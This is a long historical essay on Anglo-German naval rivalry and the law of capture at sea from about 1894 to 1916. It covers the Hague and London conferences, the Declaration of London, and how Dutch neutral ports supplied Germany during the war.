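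Britain had reassured the Americans partly by bringing its squadrons home. It could not reassure Germany in the same way, because British ships in the Thames and the Medway were about a day's steaming from the German naval base at Wilhelmshaven, and Britain needed them there to guard against the German fleet. The two governments could have agreed to give notice of large manoeuvres, which might have calmed a panic like the one in Kiel but would not have reduced Britain's ability to attack.

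A treaty fixing the size of both fleets had the best chance of working. Each side could have checked compliance by watching the other's shipyards. The treaty would also have weakened Britain's motive for another preemptive attack like the one at Copenhagen, because the German fleet would never have overtaken the British one.

Even the naval agreement Tirpitz wanted would have left Britain strong enough to attack Germany. At one stage he sought a ratio of four large British ships to every three German ones, and by 1911 he was willing to consider three to two. Four to three would have given Britain exactly the one-third advantage that he had said in 1894 an attacker needed, so Germany's safety would have depended on Britain not wanting to attack.

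Such a treaty would also have limited the ambition behind the fleet. Tirpitz writes that he supported talks with Britain, but that the navy law had to be preserved "without any tampering". As long as he insisted on that, no treaty Britain could offer him would remove its reason to fear the German fleet, and he could not stop worrying about what Britain might do to that fleet.

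## The Hague and London conferences: trading legal limits for German ships

Tirpitz would not accept any treaty that affected the navy laws. Some British Liberals thought Britain could still slow his shipbuilding by giving up its right to capture German merchant ships. Their best-known spokesman was Sir Robert Reid, a Scottish lawyer who argued for this in a letter to *The Times* in October 1905. Two months later he joined the new Liberal cabinet as Lord Chancellor, the head of the judiciary, and took the title Lord Loreburn.

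### Loreburn's case for giving up capture

Tirpitz needed money from the Reichstag, and one of his best arguments was that German trade needed protection. Under the existing law, Britain could seize every German merchant ship it met from the first day of a war. Loreburn and his allies reasoned that if Britain accepted the immunity of private property at sea, German shipowners would no longer need battleships to protect their ships, and politicians who had voted for the fleet to please them might vote against the next enlargement.

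The argument could hold even if Tirpitz did not trust Britain, as long as some members of the Reichstag did or welcomed an excuse not to raise taxes.

Loreburn also thought Britain would be giving up very little. In *Capture at Sea*, published in 1913 after he left office, he traced the right of capture to an old theory that war makes every subject of one state the enemy of every subject of the other and allows them to wage a kind of private war. He argued that conditions had changed completely since Napoleon's time. A blockaded country could now bring in goods by rail through its neighbours, and Britain had the most ships to lose because its merchant fleet was by far the largest.

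These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if capture could do Germany little harm, Germans would seem to have had little reason to build a fleet to prevent it, or to stop building once the danger had gone. A supporter of Loreburn could reply that the harm would fall on a few people with political influence. Suppose German ships stay in port during a war and neutral ships replace them at freight rates 20% higher. If freight makes up a tenth of the price of imported wheat, German millers pay only 2% more for it, but a Hamburg owner whose steamer is captured loses his whole investment. He has a strong reason to campaign for a navy, even though the country could manage without his ship.

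Support for immunity crossed party lines. In 1908 the Conservative lawyer F. E. Smith moved an amendment regretting that Britain had not accepted the principle at The Hague, as the mover of a similar motion reminded the Commons in 1914 (Hansard, *Capture of Private Property at Sea*). Fred Jowett, a Labour member, proposed protecting all enemy merchant ships except those carrying contraband (Hansard, *Maritime Commerce During War*).

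### What the critics answered

The Admiralty's main objection, which Mahan had also put to Roosevelt, was that geography meant capture at sea would hurt German shipping much more than British shipping, and that fear of capture gave German businessmen a reason to oppose war.

In "Capture at Sea" (1914), a review of Loreburn's book in the weekly magazine *The Spectator*, the reviewer asked whether war would not be more likely if it hurt only the sailors who fought it. The reviewer also denied that private property was as safe on land as Loreburn supposed, since the laws of war let an invading army levy money and requisition supplies in return for receipts. The historian Julian Corbett, who lectured to British naval officers, had already defended capture on similar grounds. According to *International Law and the Theory of War*, he and Mahan thought immunity for private property would threaten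 a navy's ability to wage economic war.

The reviewer did not believe that immunity would reduce armaments. He wrote that a country's naval spending depends mainly on the strength of the forces that might attack it, and only to a limited extent on how much trade a victor could suppress. The origins of the German fleet support this view. Tirpitz chose Britain as the enemy in 1897 because he wanted political influence, and most of the ships he built were of little use for protecting steamers.

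The review is weaker on whether promises count. The reviewer dismisses Loreburn's plan because "no paper agreement is of any value as between belligerents fighting for existence", but also asks how Britain could help France and Russia if it gave up capture and blockade. Giving them up would hinder Britain only if it kept its word. If the reviewer was right about paper agreements, a promise of immunity could not have restrained Britain in a desperate war or reassured a careful German.

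Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office who was born and educated in Germany, objected more generally to winning over Berlin with favours. In a memorandum of 1 January 1907 he argued that Germany would want a powerful navy whatever Britain did. He thought relations would never improve by "the road paved with graceful British concessions", by which he meant concessions that Britain made without believing them just or getting anything of equal value in return. This was an argument against giving up capture in the hope that the Reichstag would respond, but it did not rule out exchanging capture for an agreed limit on German ships.

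### Grey's offer

Grey settled the government's position in his instructions of 12 June 1907 to Sir Edward Fry, the retired judge who led the British delegation to that year's Hague conference. He accepted part of Loreburn's case, writing that reducing people's fear of what war would do to them removed one incentive to spend money on armaments. But he thought immunity would lead logically to the end of commercial blockade, because a blockade also interferes with merchant ships. He told Fry to oppose immunity because a country with a small army could not give up its chief means of putting pressure on an enemy.

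Grey then allowed that the British government might decide the benefits of immunity outweighed the risks if other nations were willing to cut their armies and navies so far that aggression became difficult, and if such an agreement depended on immunity.

Germany was unlikely to accept this offer. It would have had to reduce its army as well as its navy, despite lying between France and Russia. Grey was asking it to give up ships and regiments that British officials could count, in return for a promise to limit how Britain used its navy, which nobody could test until a war began.

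Before the delegates met, Germany had already refused to discuss reductions. In March 1907 the Prime Minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, published an article calling for limits on armaments. He claimed that British fleets carried "no menace across the waters of the world", because everyone knew that Britain believed in free trade and the independence of nations. Bülow, now Chancellor, told the Reichstag on 30 April that Germany would take no part in such a discussion. A comparison in the German press likened the British proposal to asking a man who expects to meet his enemy round the corner to hand over his revolver.

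At the conference the chief German delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, said the question was not pressing. A cable in the Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported that the French government considered the matter academic, although one of its delegates sympathised with Britain. In August the conference passed Fry's resolution by acclamation, according to *Limiting Armaments*. The resolution noted that military spending had risen in nearly every country since 1899, but it did not commit any government to anything.

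Grey did little to publicise his offer at home. On 20 June he refused to tell the Commons what instructions the delegates had (Hansard, 1907). On 25 July the Liberal member for Plymouth asked whether Britain would now support immunity, since most of the votes cast at The Hague had favoured it. Grey replied that capture could not be considered apart from questions such as blockade (Hansard, 1907). He did not mention armaments, the one subject on which he had told Fry that Britain might bargain.

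### Two votes at The Hague

Britain itself proposed a legal limit, the abolition of contraband. Grey had told Fry not to take the lead on this, for fear of arousing suspicion, but Frei shows that another British delegate, Lord Reay, presented the proposal anyway. Reay argued that the old rules no longer worked because railways could carry goods around any naval patrol, modern merchant ships were very large, and armies and fleets now needed so many kinds of supplies that a belligerent could call almost anything contraband.

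Sir George Clarke, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, had explained why Britain could safely accept the change in a memorandum attached to the official report that first proposed it. If an enemy could blockade an island, the island would be at its mercy whatever the law of contraband was. If the enemy could not, the island would get nearly all its imports anyway, because weapons were only a small part of them. A neutral island stood to gain from the change, since its trade had to go by sea while a continental neutral could use the railways.

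The proposal won 26 votes, with five against and four abstentions, but Britain dropped it because the five opponents were Germany, France, Russia, the United States and Montenegro. A treaty that bound small neutral countries but left out four of the largest navies would have given British shipowners little protection. Frei's explanation that the plan failed because no state wanted to limit its rights as a belligerent fits the four great powers, but not the majority of delegations, which had just voted to give those rights up.

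France, Germany and Russia had an obvious reason to object. Britain could blockade them but they could not blockade Britain, so in a war against it the law of contraband gave them their main lawful ground for stopping neutral ships. The American vote is harder to explain, because American exporters would have benefited whenever their country was neutral. But the US Navy had withdrawn its own code of restraint in 1904 for fear of fighting at a disadvantage, and by 1907 it was strong enough to have some use for belligerent rights. After the vote, the delegates tried and failed to agree on lists of contraband instead.

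The delegations had already voted on the American proposal for immunity, on 17 July. It received 21 votes to 11, with one abstention and eleven delegations absent. The 21 votes fell short of an absolute majority of the 44 participating states, and the Auckland Star's *Private Property and Immunity* (1907) reported that the result therefore counted as a rejection.

| Power | Abolish contraband | Make private property immune from capture |
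|---|---|---|
| Britain | For | Against |
| Germany | Against | For, with conditions |
| France | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | For |

Britain and Germany each backed the proposal that would harm it less in a war between them, while France and Russia backed neither. France still had cruisers for raiding commerce, and after 1904 it was more likely to need British help against Germany than to fight Britain. The same was becoming true of Russia. Its delegate, the jurist Fyodor Martens, objected that immunity would let merchants profit from a war. The Spectator noticed in 1914 that the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had voted for immunity and the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia against it.

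Germany's vote committed it to less than the table suggests. The Auckland Star reported that both Germany and Britain insisted on settling contraband and blockade before dealing with capture. This condition was sensible, since a rule protecting German steamers would be worth little if Britain could still stop their cargoes as contraband or under a blockade. But it also made the vote safe for Germany, which could support immunity in public knowing that Britain would block the proposal and that the condition offered a way out if Britain changed its mind.

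### Germany's own disagreement

German support for immunity was older than the German battle fleet. Prussia, Austria and Italy left each other's merchant ships alone in their war of 1866. In July 1870 Prussia promised to spare French merchant ships too. France did not do the same, and in January 1871, with French cruisers still taking German ships, Prussia withdrew the promise. So German diplomats had a tradition of immunity to uphold, and a recent example of one-sided restraint that had lasted about six months.

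The question of immunity for merchant ships came back when Roosevelt's government called for a second Hague conference in 1904, and the German Foreign Office, the Admiralty Staff and Tirpitz's Navy Office argued about it until 1907. The historian Jost Dülffer treated the dispute as a debate about Germany's future as a world power. The Foreign Office had good reasons to accept immunity. It would protect what was now one of the world's largest merchant fleets, please the Americans, and leave Britain to explain its refusal.

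The choice was more difficult for the navy. The Admiralty Staff, which drew up the war plans, could see that German merchant ships would disappear from the oceans soon after a war with Britain began. But Germany's fast liners, once armed, might do considerable damage to British trade before cruisers caught them. Germany also had reason to keep the rights that a great navy could use, if it expected to have one someday.

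By most accounts Tirpitz opposed immunity. The threat to British shipping was one of Germany's few ways to hurt Britain directly, and it might make London merchants press for peace. Immunity would also have deprived the navy of a popular argument for more ships. Loreburn hoped for this result, so he had probably judged German politics better than his critics allowed. His assumption that the fleet would stop growing without that argument was weaker, because Tirpitz and the Kaiser had several others.

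Britain never gave up the right of capture, so nobody can be certain how the Reichstag would have responded if it had. At The Hague, Germany defended the right to convert merchant ships into warships on the high seas, which suggests that its navy valued capture for its own use. Converted liners would have been of little use as raiders if the law protected the ships they were meant to hunt.

### Bargaining in London

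Britain still wanted the law settled before it accepted the prize court. In a report summarised in *The Hague Conference* (1908), Fry complained that the large conference had been slow and confusing, and that small states' claims to equality might drive the great powers to act by themselves. Grey invited only the main maritime states to London, where they met from December 1908 to February 1909.

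Britain, Germany and the other powers were now trading concessions on one legal rule for concessions on another, and none offered any on warships. They had several old disputes to settle besides contraband.

| Question | Britain's position | The rival position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a blockading ship warn each merchant ship before it can seize her? | No, if she already knows of the blockade | Yes (France) | Britain's rule |
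| Where may a navy seize a ship heading for a blockaded port? | Anywhere on her voyage | Only near the blockade (continental powers) | Within the area of operations, or after an unbroken chase from it |
| May a captor sink a neutral ship? | No, it must release her if it can't bring her in | Yes, when necessary (Russia, Germany) | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| May merchant ships become warships at sea? | No, only in port | Yes (Germany, France, Russia) | No agreement |
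| What makes goods enemy property? | Where the owner lives | The owner's nationality (most continental powers) | No agreement |

The first row mattered more than it may seem to. Desart (1911), the chief British delegate, explained in *Memorandum by the Earl of Desart* that under the French rule a captain could try to run a blockade at no risk, because a cruiser that caught him could only warn him and turn him back, and he could try again the next night.

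In return, Britain made the concession in the second row. Desart admitted that it was giving up the right, which its courts had upheld in theory, to seize a blockade-runner at any stage of the voyage out or home. The practical loss was probably small. A steamer sailing from New York to Hamburg during a British blockade of the German coast would have to cross the blockaders' area before she could deliver anything. The old rule would have let a cruiser seize her off Long Island, while the new one made Britain wait until she reached the North Sea, where most of its warships would be anyway. The naval historian Christopher Martin argues that the Admiralty shaped these rules to suit its newer and faster ships.

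The rules also helped the side with the most ships by leaving the size of the blockaders' area vague. A weak navy with a few cruisers outside one harbour could claim only a small area, while a strong navy could spread several lines of ships across the approaches to a coast and claim everything between them. With conditional contraband cut back, blockade became the main lawful way to stop neutral trade, and few countries apart from Britain could maintain a blockade against a major opponent.

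Frei regards the conference as a British success and the limits on searching neutral ships as a minor concession. Germany did well too, since the free list protected the cotton and ores its factories needed and the rule on conditional contraband kept Rotterdam open for food. Russia kept a version of its right to sink prizes, over which it had quarrelled with Britain in 1904. American farmers got protection for their cotton. France gave up its rule on blockade warnings but kept its freedom to convert merchant ships.

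With no agreement on converted merchant ships, the suspicion grew. A German article of about 1913, *Kommt die Kaperei wieder?* ("Is privateering coming back?"), describes Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, defending a plan to put guns on British merchant ships in peacetime. Churchill pointed out that certain powers had reserved the right to convert theirs at sea. Germany was one of them, and this had alarmed the British. The British plan in turn alarmed Germans, and the writer objected that Britain might arm an unlimited number of ships.

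### The Lords reject the bill

Most British critics of the Declaration of London worried about feeding Britain and cared little about how the declaration looked from Berlin. Article 34 allowed a captor to presume that food was meant for the enemy's forces if it was going to a fortified place or to a port that served those forces as a base. An enemy might claim that almost any large British port fitted that description. Germany could import wheat safely through the neutral port of Rotterdam, but Britain had no neutral neighbour connected to it by rail.

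The Evening Post's *Rules of War* (1911) gives a sample of the campaign. Lord Inverclyde, a leading shipowner, asked whether the government's wish to ratify was an admission that the navy could not protect the trade routes. Sir John Taverner, who represented the Australian state of Victoria in London, called ratification "a heathen policy" because Britain depended on food from overseas. Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle said that no signatory would observe the Declaration in a war, and that its blockade rules would hamper British commanders. These two claims conflict, because the rules could hamper British commanders only if Britain observed them.

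Loreburn now had to defend a code that stopped well short of what he wanted. In March 1911 he spoke for the government when the House of Lords debated a motion for a Royal Commission on the Declaration, and called the subject one of "great complication and also of great delicacy" (Hansard, 1911). The Naval Prize Bill, which would have let British courts and ships work under the new international court, passed the Commons in December, but the Lords rejected it on the 12th by 145 votes to 53.

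The defeat need not have been final. Under the Parliament Act, passed that August, the Commons could override the Lords by passing a bill in three successive sessions. The government was ready to do this for Irish home rule but let the prize bill drop. A foreign diplomat could reasonably have learned more from that decision than from the vote, because it showed how much effort ministers would make to bind themselves.

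The critics' anger suggested to foreigners that Grey's government had given something up by signing the code, which made its intentions look a little better. But their campaign also showed that a future government might take a different view. Suppose a German official puts the chance that Grey's government would respect neutral trade in a war at 75%, and the chance that a Conservative government would at 30%. If he sees a one-in-three chance that the Conservatives will be in power when war comes, his overall estimate is only 60%.

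Other governments did not treat the code as dead after the Lords rejected it. The American Senate consented to it four months later. The French navy's instructions of December 1912, also issued after the vote, followed the Declaration in most respects, and so did the prize rules that Germany had prepared in 1909 and did not replace. French lawyers also took the new law seriously. Dupuis (1911), published before the Lords' vote, wrote in *Le droit de la guerre* that twelve years earlier nobody could have foreseen the considerable work done at The Hague and London.

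These decisions are weak evidence that anyone trusted Britain. A navy has to give its captains some rules, and the Declaration was the only detailed set that the main powers had agreed on. Each government could follow it and remain free to stop.

The most bitter German comment dates from the war. *Die deutsche Aufgabe an der Fortentwicklung des Seekriegsrechts*, an article written after October 1914, quoted the British campaigner Gibson Bowles, who was pleased that Britain had never ratified the Declaration and called it dead. Bowles thought the Foreign Office had followed it at first only to save face. By then Germans had good reason to see the defeat of 1911 as a warning, but this does not show that they saw it that way in 1911.

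The Lords' vote cannot explain the next German navy law either. Tirpitz began pressing for the law late in the summer of 1911, three months before the peers voted. His opportunity came when Germany had to back down in a second crisis with France over Morocco, in which Britain openly supported the French.

### Haldane in Berlin

In February 1912 the British government tried to bargain directly with Germany over ships. Albert Ballin, who ran the Hamburg-America shipping line, and Sir Ernest Cassel, a German-born banker in London, had arranged the contact. The cabinet sent the war minister, Richard Haldane, who had studied in Germany and spoke the language well. He met the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and then the Kaiser and Tirpitz.

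The British wanted Germany to drop or slow the coming enlargement of its fleet, and were prepared to be helpful about colonies in Africa and the railway Germany was building towards Baghdad. Bethmann wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany was at war, though his draft limited this to wars in which Germany could not be called the aggressor. Grey would offer only a promise that Britain would not make an unprovoked attack on Germany or pursue an aggressive policy towards it.

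If Russia attacked Austria-Hungary and Germany came to Austria's aid, Bethmann's wording might oblige Britain to stand aside while Germany fought France, whereas Grey's would leave Britain free to decide. According to *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the mission, Britain also refused any firm assurance that it would not join a French war of revenge, even after Bethmann had given up his demand for absolute neutrality. A 1938 *Spectator* review of the British documents concluded that the two governments were negotiating at cross-purposes, because the British thought settling a few disputes would be enough to improve relations, while the Germans were preparing for a European war they thought inevitable.

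Tirpitz would agree only to postpone some of the new ships, and the talks failed in the spring. The Reichstag passed the navy law in June by a large majority.

Britain's willingness to talk had strengthened the case for the German fleet. The Kaiser's biographer John Röhl writes that Wilhelm took it as proof that the British had come round purely out of fear of his battleships. If he believed that, each further concession would have seemed to him a reason to build more. Marschall, Germany's former delegate at The Hague, became ambassador in London that year. By Tirpitz's account, Marschall believed that the British respected competitors more the more firmly they stood their ground.

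Capture at sea does not seem to have been part of the bargaining. The drafts dealt with fleets, neutrality and colonies, and although someone may have mentioned capture in conversation, neither government made it a condition. Grey had tied his 1907 offer of immunity to a general reduction of armies and navies, which Haldane was not there to negotiate. The offer would otherwise have suited the talks, since Britain now wanted a reduction in armaments from the country whose merchant ships had the most to gain from immunity.

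Bethmann also had little need to ask for immunity, because British neutrality would have given him far more. A neutral Britain would have captured no German ships, and its merchants and navy would have had an interest in keeping trade with Germany open, as German planners had expected in Caprivi's time. Neutrality would also have left France and Russia without British help on land. Grey would not promise neutrality in return for fewer German battleships, and immunity alone would still have left the British navy free to blockade the German coast.

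## British war plans and German reliance on neutral ports, 1908 to 1916

After the 1912 talks failed, no treaty limited the British and German fleets, and the Declaration of London was still unratified. Officials in London and Berlin had to plan for war without knowing whether Britain would follow the declaration anyway and let wheat bound for the German army through to Rotterdam.

### What the Admiralty intended

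Fisher was still Britain's senior admiral when the London conference met. In the account that Christopher Martin calls standard among historians, Fisher let the diplomats negotiate the code only because he meant to ignore it, along with any other inconvenient treaty, when war came. He certainly talked that way, and liked to say that moderation in war was imbecility. But he enjoyed shocking people, and much of what he threatened never happened. He also retired in January 1910, so he could not count on making the decision himself.

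Martin thinks the Admiralty helped to write the Declaration of London because it expected to use it. Frei agrees and adds that the Declaration became an integral part of British war planning. On this view, Britain meant to keep its promise because the rules served its own interests.

The 1909 code may not have suited the Admiralty for long. Mines, torpedoes, submarines and heavy coastal guns had made it dangerous to keep ships near the German coast. Kramer (2020) explains in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* that the Admiralty therefore decided in 1913 on a "distant blockade", which in wartime stretched from the English Channel to Norway. Ships that far out would stand between the Atlantic and the ports of the Netherlands and Denmark, and the code forbade a blockading force to bar access to neutral ports. The navy would have to rely instead on the law of contraband, where the code restricted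 it most. So the Admiralty could have negotiated in good faith in 1909 and found four years later that the rules no longer suited its plans.

Avner Offer's *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989) is closer to the standard account. Offer reconstructed the Admiralty's plans for attacking Germany's supplies of food and raw materials, and concluded that Fisher and the men around him did not expect the law to stop them. The planning is well documented. According to Kramer, the Naval Intelligence Department began work on it in 1905, and the planners expected the effect to be slow.

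Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) describes a plan meant to work much faster. According to the historian Martin Horn's summary in *Economic Planning before 1914* (1914-1918-Online), Lambert argues that the Admiralty hoped to make the German economy collapse quickly by cutting Germany's cables and sea trade and by using London's hold on world finance. In Lambert's account, the cabinet approved the plan in 1912 but dropped it soon after war broke out because it feared the reactions of the City of London and the United States. Kramer thinks the evidence for such a plan is sparse and that Lambert can sustain his argument only by ignoring most of the documents.

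Britain could have done Germany a great deal of harm while keeping every rule. Much of what Lambert describes would have been legal under either declaration, since neither obliged British banks to lend to German importers or British shipowners to carry their grain. Before the war Germany imported 97% of its vegetable fats and oils, and Kramer reports that almost half the oil-seeds came from the British Empire, which could stop selling them.

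Isabel Hull, in *A Scrap of Paper* (2014), defends British conduct more broadly. She argues that ministers and officials treated international law as a real constraint and tried to justify each departure from it, while German leaders were more willing to say that military necessity overrode the law. Her case rests mainly on what governments did during the war, so it is better evidence of how British ministers behaved under pressure than of what Fisher had in mind in 1909.

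Britain may have had no single intention. *Failing to Prepare for the Great War?* describes one school of historians who think Britain had committed itself to fighting on land beside France, and another who think its main weapon was economic warfare. The paper's subtitle refers to "the absence of grand strategy". If British planning was that unsettled, what happened to the code depended on who won the argument among admirals, diplomats and lawyers once war had begun.

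### The Dutch and Belgian ports

That argument had already started in the Committee of Imperial Defence, which discussed trade with the enemy on 6 December 1912. The committee's *Minutes of the 121st Meeting, January 7, 1913* (1913) give the first draft of its conclusion. According to the draft, putting the greatest possible economic pressure on Germany required that the Netherlands and Belgium be "compelled to declare at the outset" which side they were on.

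The Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, told the January meeting that he thought this went rather further than the members had intended. The Committee of Imperial Defence recorded his replacement text, in which the two countries should be either "entirely friendly" or "definitely hostile". Britain would limit their overseas trade if they were friendly and extend the blockade to their ports if they were hostile.

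Under the 1909 code, Britain had to let army wheat through to Rotterdam only if the Netherlands was neutral. Asquith's text covers the other two possibilities. A friendly Dutch government could agree to import no more than its own people needed, and Britain could lawfully blockade the Netherlands if it was an enemy. Ministers who planned to ignore Dutch rights would have had less reason to care which side the Dutch were on, so the minutes suggest that the committee regarded Dutch neutrality as a real obstacle. They also show that it wanted the obstacle removed, which would have alarmed anyone counting on Rotterdam.

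In this passage, the committee was describing the conditions for maximum economic pressure. It did not decide to attack anyone, although some historians have taken the passage as proof that Britain would have violated Belgian neutrality if Germany had not done so first.

Others in London saw advantages in a neutral Netherlands. A Foreign Office memorandum written early in 1911 advised against obstructing Dutch plans for new coastal defences because they might keep Germany from occupying the country. Abbenhuis (2006) explains in *The Art of Staying Neutral* that Britain stood to lose if the Dutch joined the war on either side. The German army would probably overrun them before help could arrive, giving Germany ports on the North Sea and airfields within range of England. Even so, Winston Churchill wrote in September 1914 that "from a purely naval point of view" war with the Dutch would be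 better than their neutrality.

### What outsiders could see

The committee's minutes were secret, so a German observer had no access to any of this. He could follow the public quarrel over the code and see that the government had let the prize bill drop, but he could not see that naval planners had built the code into their work, which might have reassured him, or that ministers had discussed Rotterdam, which would have worried him.

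Stolen papers might not have helped much. Historians have had access to most of the files for decades and still disagree about what the Admiralty intended.

The Dutch had even more reason than the Germans to hope that the code would hold, but they were also sceptical. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Military and Strategy (The Netherlands)*, most Dutch experts thought a blockade of their coast would violate Dutch neutrality even if warships stayed outside Dutch waters, and that it might justify going to war. The experts also doubted that the unratified Declaration of London would be valid in a war. The Dutch army and navy had already held large exercises on the coast in 1907, and a new military coastguard was preparing for a surprise invasion from the sea.

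### Moltke's "windpipe"

The best evidence that a German planner counted on British restraint is a change in the plan for invading France. In 1905 Count Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, planned to send part of the army across the Dutch province of Limburg as well as through Belgium. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, gave up the Dutch route in 1908. According to Abbenhuis, the army therefore lost the use of five railway lines into Belgium and had to cross a narrow stretch of the Belgian border, past the fortress of Liège.

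Moltke wanted the Netherlands to remain the "windpipe" through which Germany could "breathe" until it had defeated Russia. Rotterdam was the second most important gateway for Germany's overseas imports, and the Dutch East Indies produced rubber, tin, petroleum and quinine. If the Dutch entered the war, all this would go to Germany's enemies.

Moltke also made a legal argument in a 1911 note, which the historian Gerhard Ritter later published. He reasoned that if Britain declared war because Germany had violated Belgian neutrality, it could not then violate Dutch neutrality, because it would be breaking the law it claimed to be fighting for.

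Moltke expected Britain to respect Dutch neutrality because Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality would make the British need to look like defenders of small neutral countries. He did not think they were especially honest. His prediction was right. The day after it entered the war, the British government announced that it would respect Dutch neutrality as long as the Dutch gave it the same rights as its enemies.

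Moltke knew that Britain could respect Dutch territory and still stop cargoes from reaching Germany. *Trade in War*, a history of commerce between enemies, describes an assessment of February 1914 in which he pointed out that most of Germany's seaborne imports came through the Strait of Gibraltar and the English Channel. Britain could easily close both to ships bound for Germany.

He also had strong military reasons to avoid the Netherlands, which might have been enough on their own. The Germans would have had to defeat a Dutch army of about 200,000 men while racing to reach Paris, and a British force might have landed on the Schelde and marched on Antwerp. He accepted a real military disadvantage to keep Rotterdam open as insurance against a longer war, but his plan for beating France did not depend on wheat arriving there or on British restraint.

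### German plans for a siege

The civil and military officials who planned Germany's wartime economy were more pessimistic. In November 1912 the military members of their Economic Mobilization Committee told the committee to assume the worst. They expected Britain to close the North Sea and the entrance to the Baltic, leaving only the crossings to Denmark and Sweden open. According to *Trade in War*, the planners thought Britain would break the law and seize even neutral grain bound for neutral ports, because it might end up in Germany.

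German planners expected France and Russia to behave better than Britain. In a war against only those two powers, they expected most overseas trade to continue and thought that the supply of grain would depend on how the two enemies treated contraband. Caprivi had described a war without Britain in much the same way twenty years earlier.

German planners were otherwise pessimistic about Britain, but they thought American grain might still reach Germany through Rotterdam because they believed the United States was strong enough to make Britain respect American rights. This hope did not depend on trusting British promises.

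A hypothetical example separates German trust in British restraint from German confidence in American pressure. Suppose a German official sees a 10% chance that Britain will respect neutral trade voluntarily and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that Washington will force it to let American cargoes through. He would then put the chance of American wheat reaching Rotterdam at 55%, with more than four-fifths of that coming from his confidence in Washington. If Britain ratified a new treaty and his trust in its word doubled to 20%, the total would rise only to 60%. If he instead lost all confidence in Washington, it would fall to 10%.

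German planners did not rely heavily even on the Americans. Most Dutch trade travelled in British ships, which would not carry grain for Germany, and there were too few Dutch and American ships to replace them. Britain and France might also claim the right to buy any food they found on American ships. The German army made arrangements with suppliers in Sweden in case the Dutch came into the war, but these could not have fed the population.

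A proposal to let German merchant ships trade under the American flag failed. The planners read the Declaration of London as requiring a ship to change flags at least sixty days before war broke out, and nobody could know that date in advance. They followed this rule even though they doubted that Britain would respect a change of flag that complied with it.

The finance ministry reported that Germany could counter a blockade only by accumulating supplies. But when the committee asked about buying large reserves in a crisis, the finance administration refused because of the expense. Manufacturers told the government that most industries, including the cotton mills and chemical works, had raw materials for about three weeks. According to Horn's summary, Offer concluded that years of official discussion about food had produced almost nothing.

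The planners assumed in their own papers that Britain would cut Germany off, so these empty warehouses are not a sign that Germany trusted Britain. They had other reasons for doing so little. The General Staff expected to win in three or four months, and Horn reports that it did not like to admit that Germany was vulnerable to economic pressure. The interior ministry also concluded in several memoranda between 1912 and 1914 that German farms could feed the country in a war. Pre-war estimates put the imported share of Germany's food at only 10% to 20%.

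Germany's prize regulations of 1909, which it put into force in August 1914, largely followed the Declaration of London, but this is not evidence that Germany trusted Britain either. Because Germany had few cruisers for the rules to restrict and many cargoes they could protect, it gained by observing them and inviting Britain to do the same, whatever German officials thought of British sincerity.

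### The code in wartime

On 6 August 1914 the United States asked the countries at war to follow the Declaration of London as it stood. Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed, on condition that their enemies did too.

Britain answered on 20 August, sixteen days after entering the war, with an Order in Council, a decree that ministers issue in the king's name. The order put the code into force as if Britain had ratified it, but with several changes, one of which overrode Article 35. Conditional contraband on its way to the enemy's forces or government was now liable to capture "to whatever port the vessel is bound" (London Gazette, 1914). A British captain who stopped a Dutch steamer carrying the German army's wheat to Rotterdam no longer had to let it go.

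In Frei's account, Grey, the Foreign Secretary, suggested the change, and the cabinet approved it despite opposition from the Admiralty and the Law Officers. This does not fit the claim that the Admiralty had always meant to discard the code.

Within a few weeks British warships had brought in more than fifty neutral ships bound for neutral ports. The Law Officers objected again, because British practice did not allow the navy to hold a ship without substantial evidence against it. As the restrictions spread, they declared many of them contrary to international law and warned that the precedents might have unforeseeable consequences. A similar warning had kept food off the British contraband list in 1899, when Britain was fighting the Boer republics, which could not threaten its survival. In the far more dangerous war of 1914, the cabinet overruled its lawyers.

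| Date | What Britain did | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1914 | Claimed the right to seize conditional contraband bound for neutral ports | Overrode Article 35 |
| 29 October 1914 | Made metals absolute contraband | Overrode part of the free list |
| 11 March 1915 | Undertook to stop all goods going to or coming from Germany | Set aside most protection for neutral trade |
| April 1916 | Dropped the distinction between absolute and conditional contraband | Ended special treatment for food |
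| July 1916 | Formally withdrew from the Declaration of London | Ended the code |

The order of March 1915 went further than the others. It stopped German exports in neutral ships, including goods that were not contraband. This was contrary to the second rule of the Declaration of Paris, which, unlike the code of 1909, was a treaty in force. The British government defended the order as a reprisal for German submarine attacks.

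Britain also avoided publicly calling the new measures a blockade, since they did not meet the legal definition of one. In a note of protest reprinted in *Nelson's History of the War. Vol. XI*, the Americans pointed out that Britain's order of October 1914 had adopted the code's chapter on blockade unchanged, including its protection of neutral ports. A British statement in the same volume says that the Allies had thought it "convenient" to adopt the code so that their forces would all follow the same procedure. Lawyers could defend that description of an unratified text, but a rival that had relied on the code would have learned that Britain felt little obligation to follow it.

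### Who kept Rotterdam open

German officials were surprised that a good deal of trade survived. According to Kramer, exports from New York to Germany fell from $90.7 million in the year or so before the war to $5.8 million in the first year of it, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million, which almost exactly made up the difference. The Dutch sold their produce to Germany and imported food from overseas to replace it. Abbenhuis estimates that the Netherlands supplied half of Germany's agricultural imports in 1915 and 1916. Bethmann Hollweg told a secret meeting of politicians that without food from the neutrals Germany would have lost the war early in 1916.

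Neutral ports, Moltke's "windpipe", kept supplying Germany for about two years, even though Britain quickly departed from the code. British ministers feared pushing the Dutch or the Swedes into the war on Germany's side, so they preferred to negotiate. From the summer of 1915 they reached agreements that let neutral countries import no more of certain goods than they had before the war. This was close to what Asquith had proposed in 1912 for a "friendly" Netherlands. The neutrals' bargaining power gave German supplies partial protection that British law did not provide.

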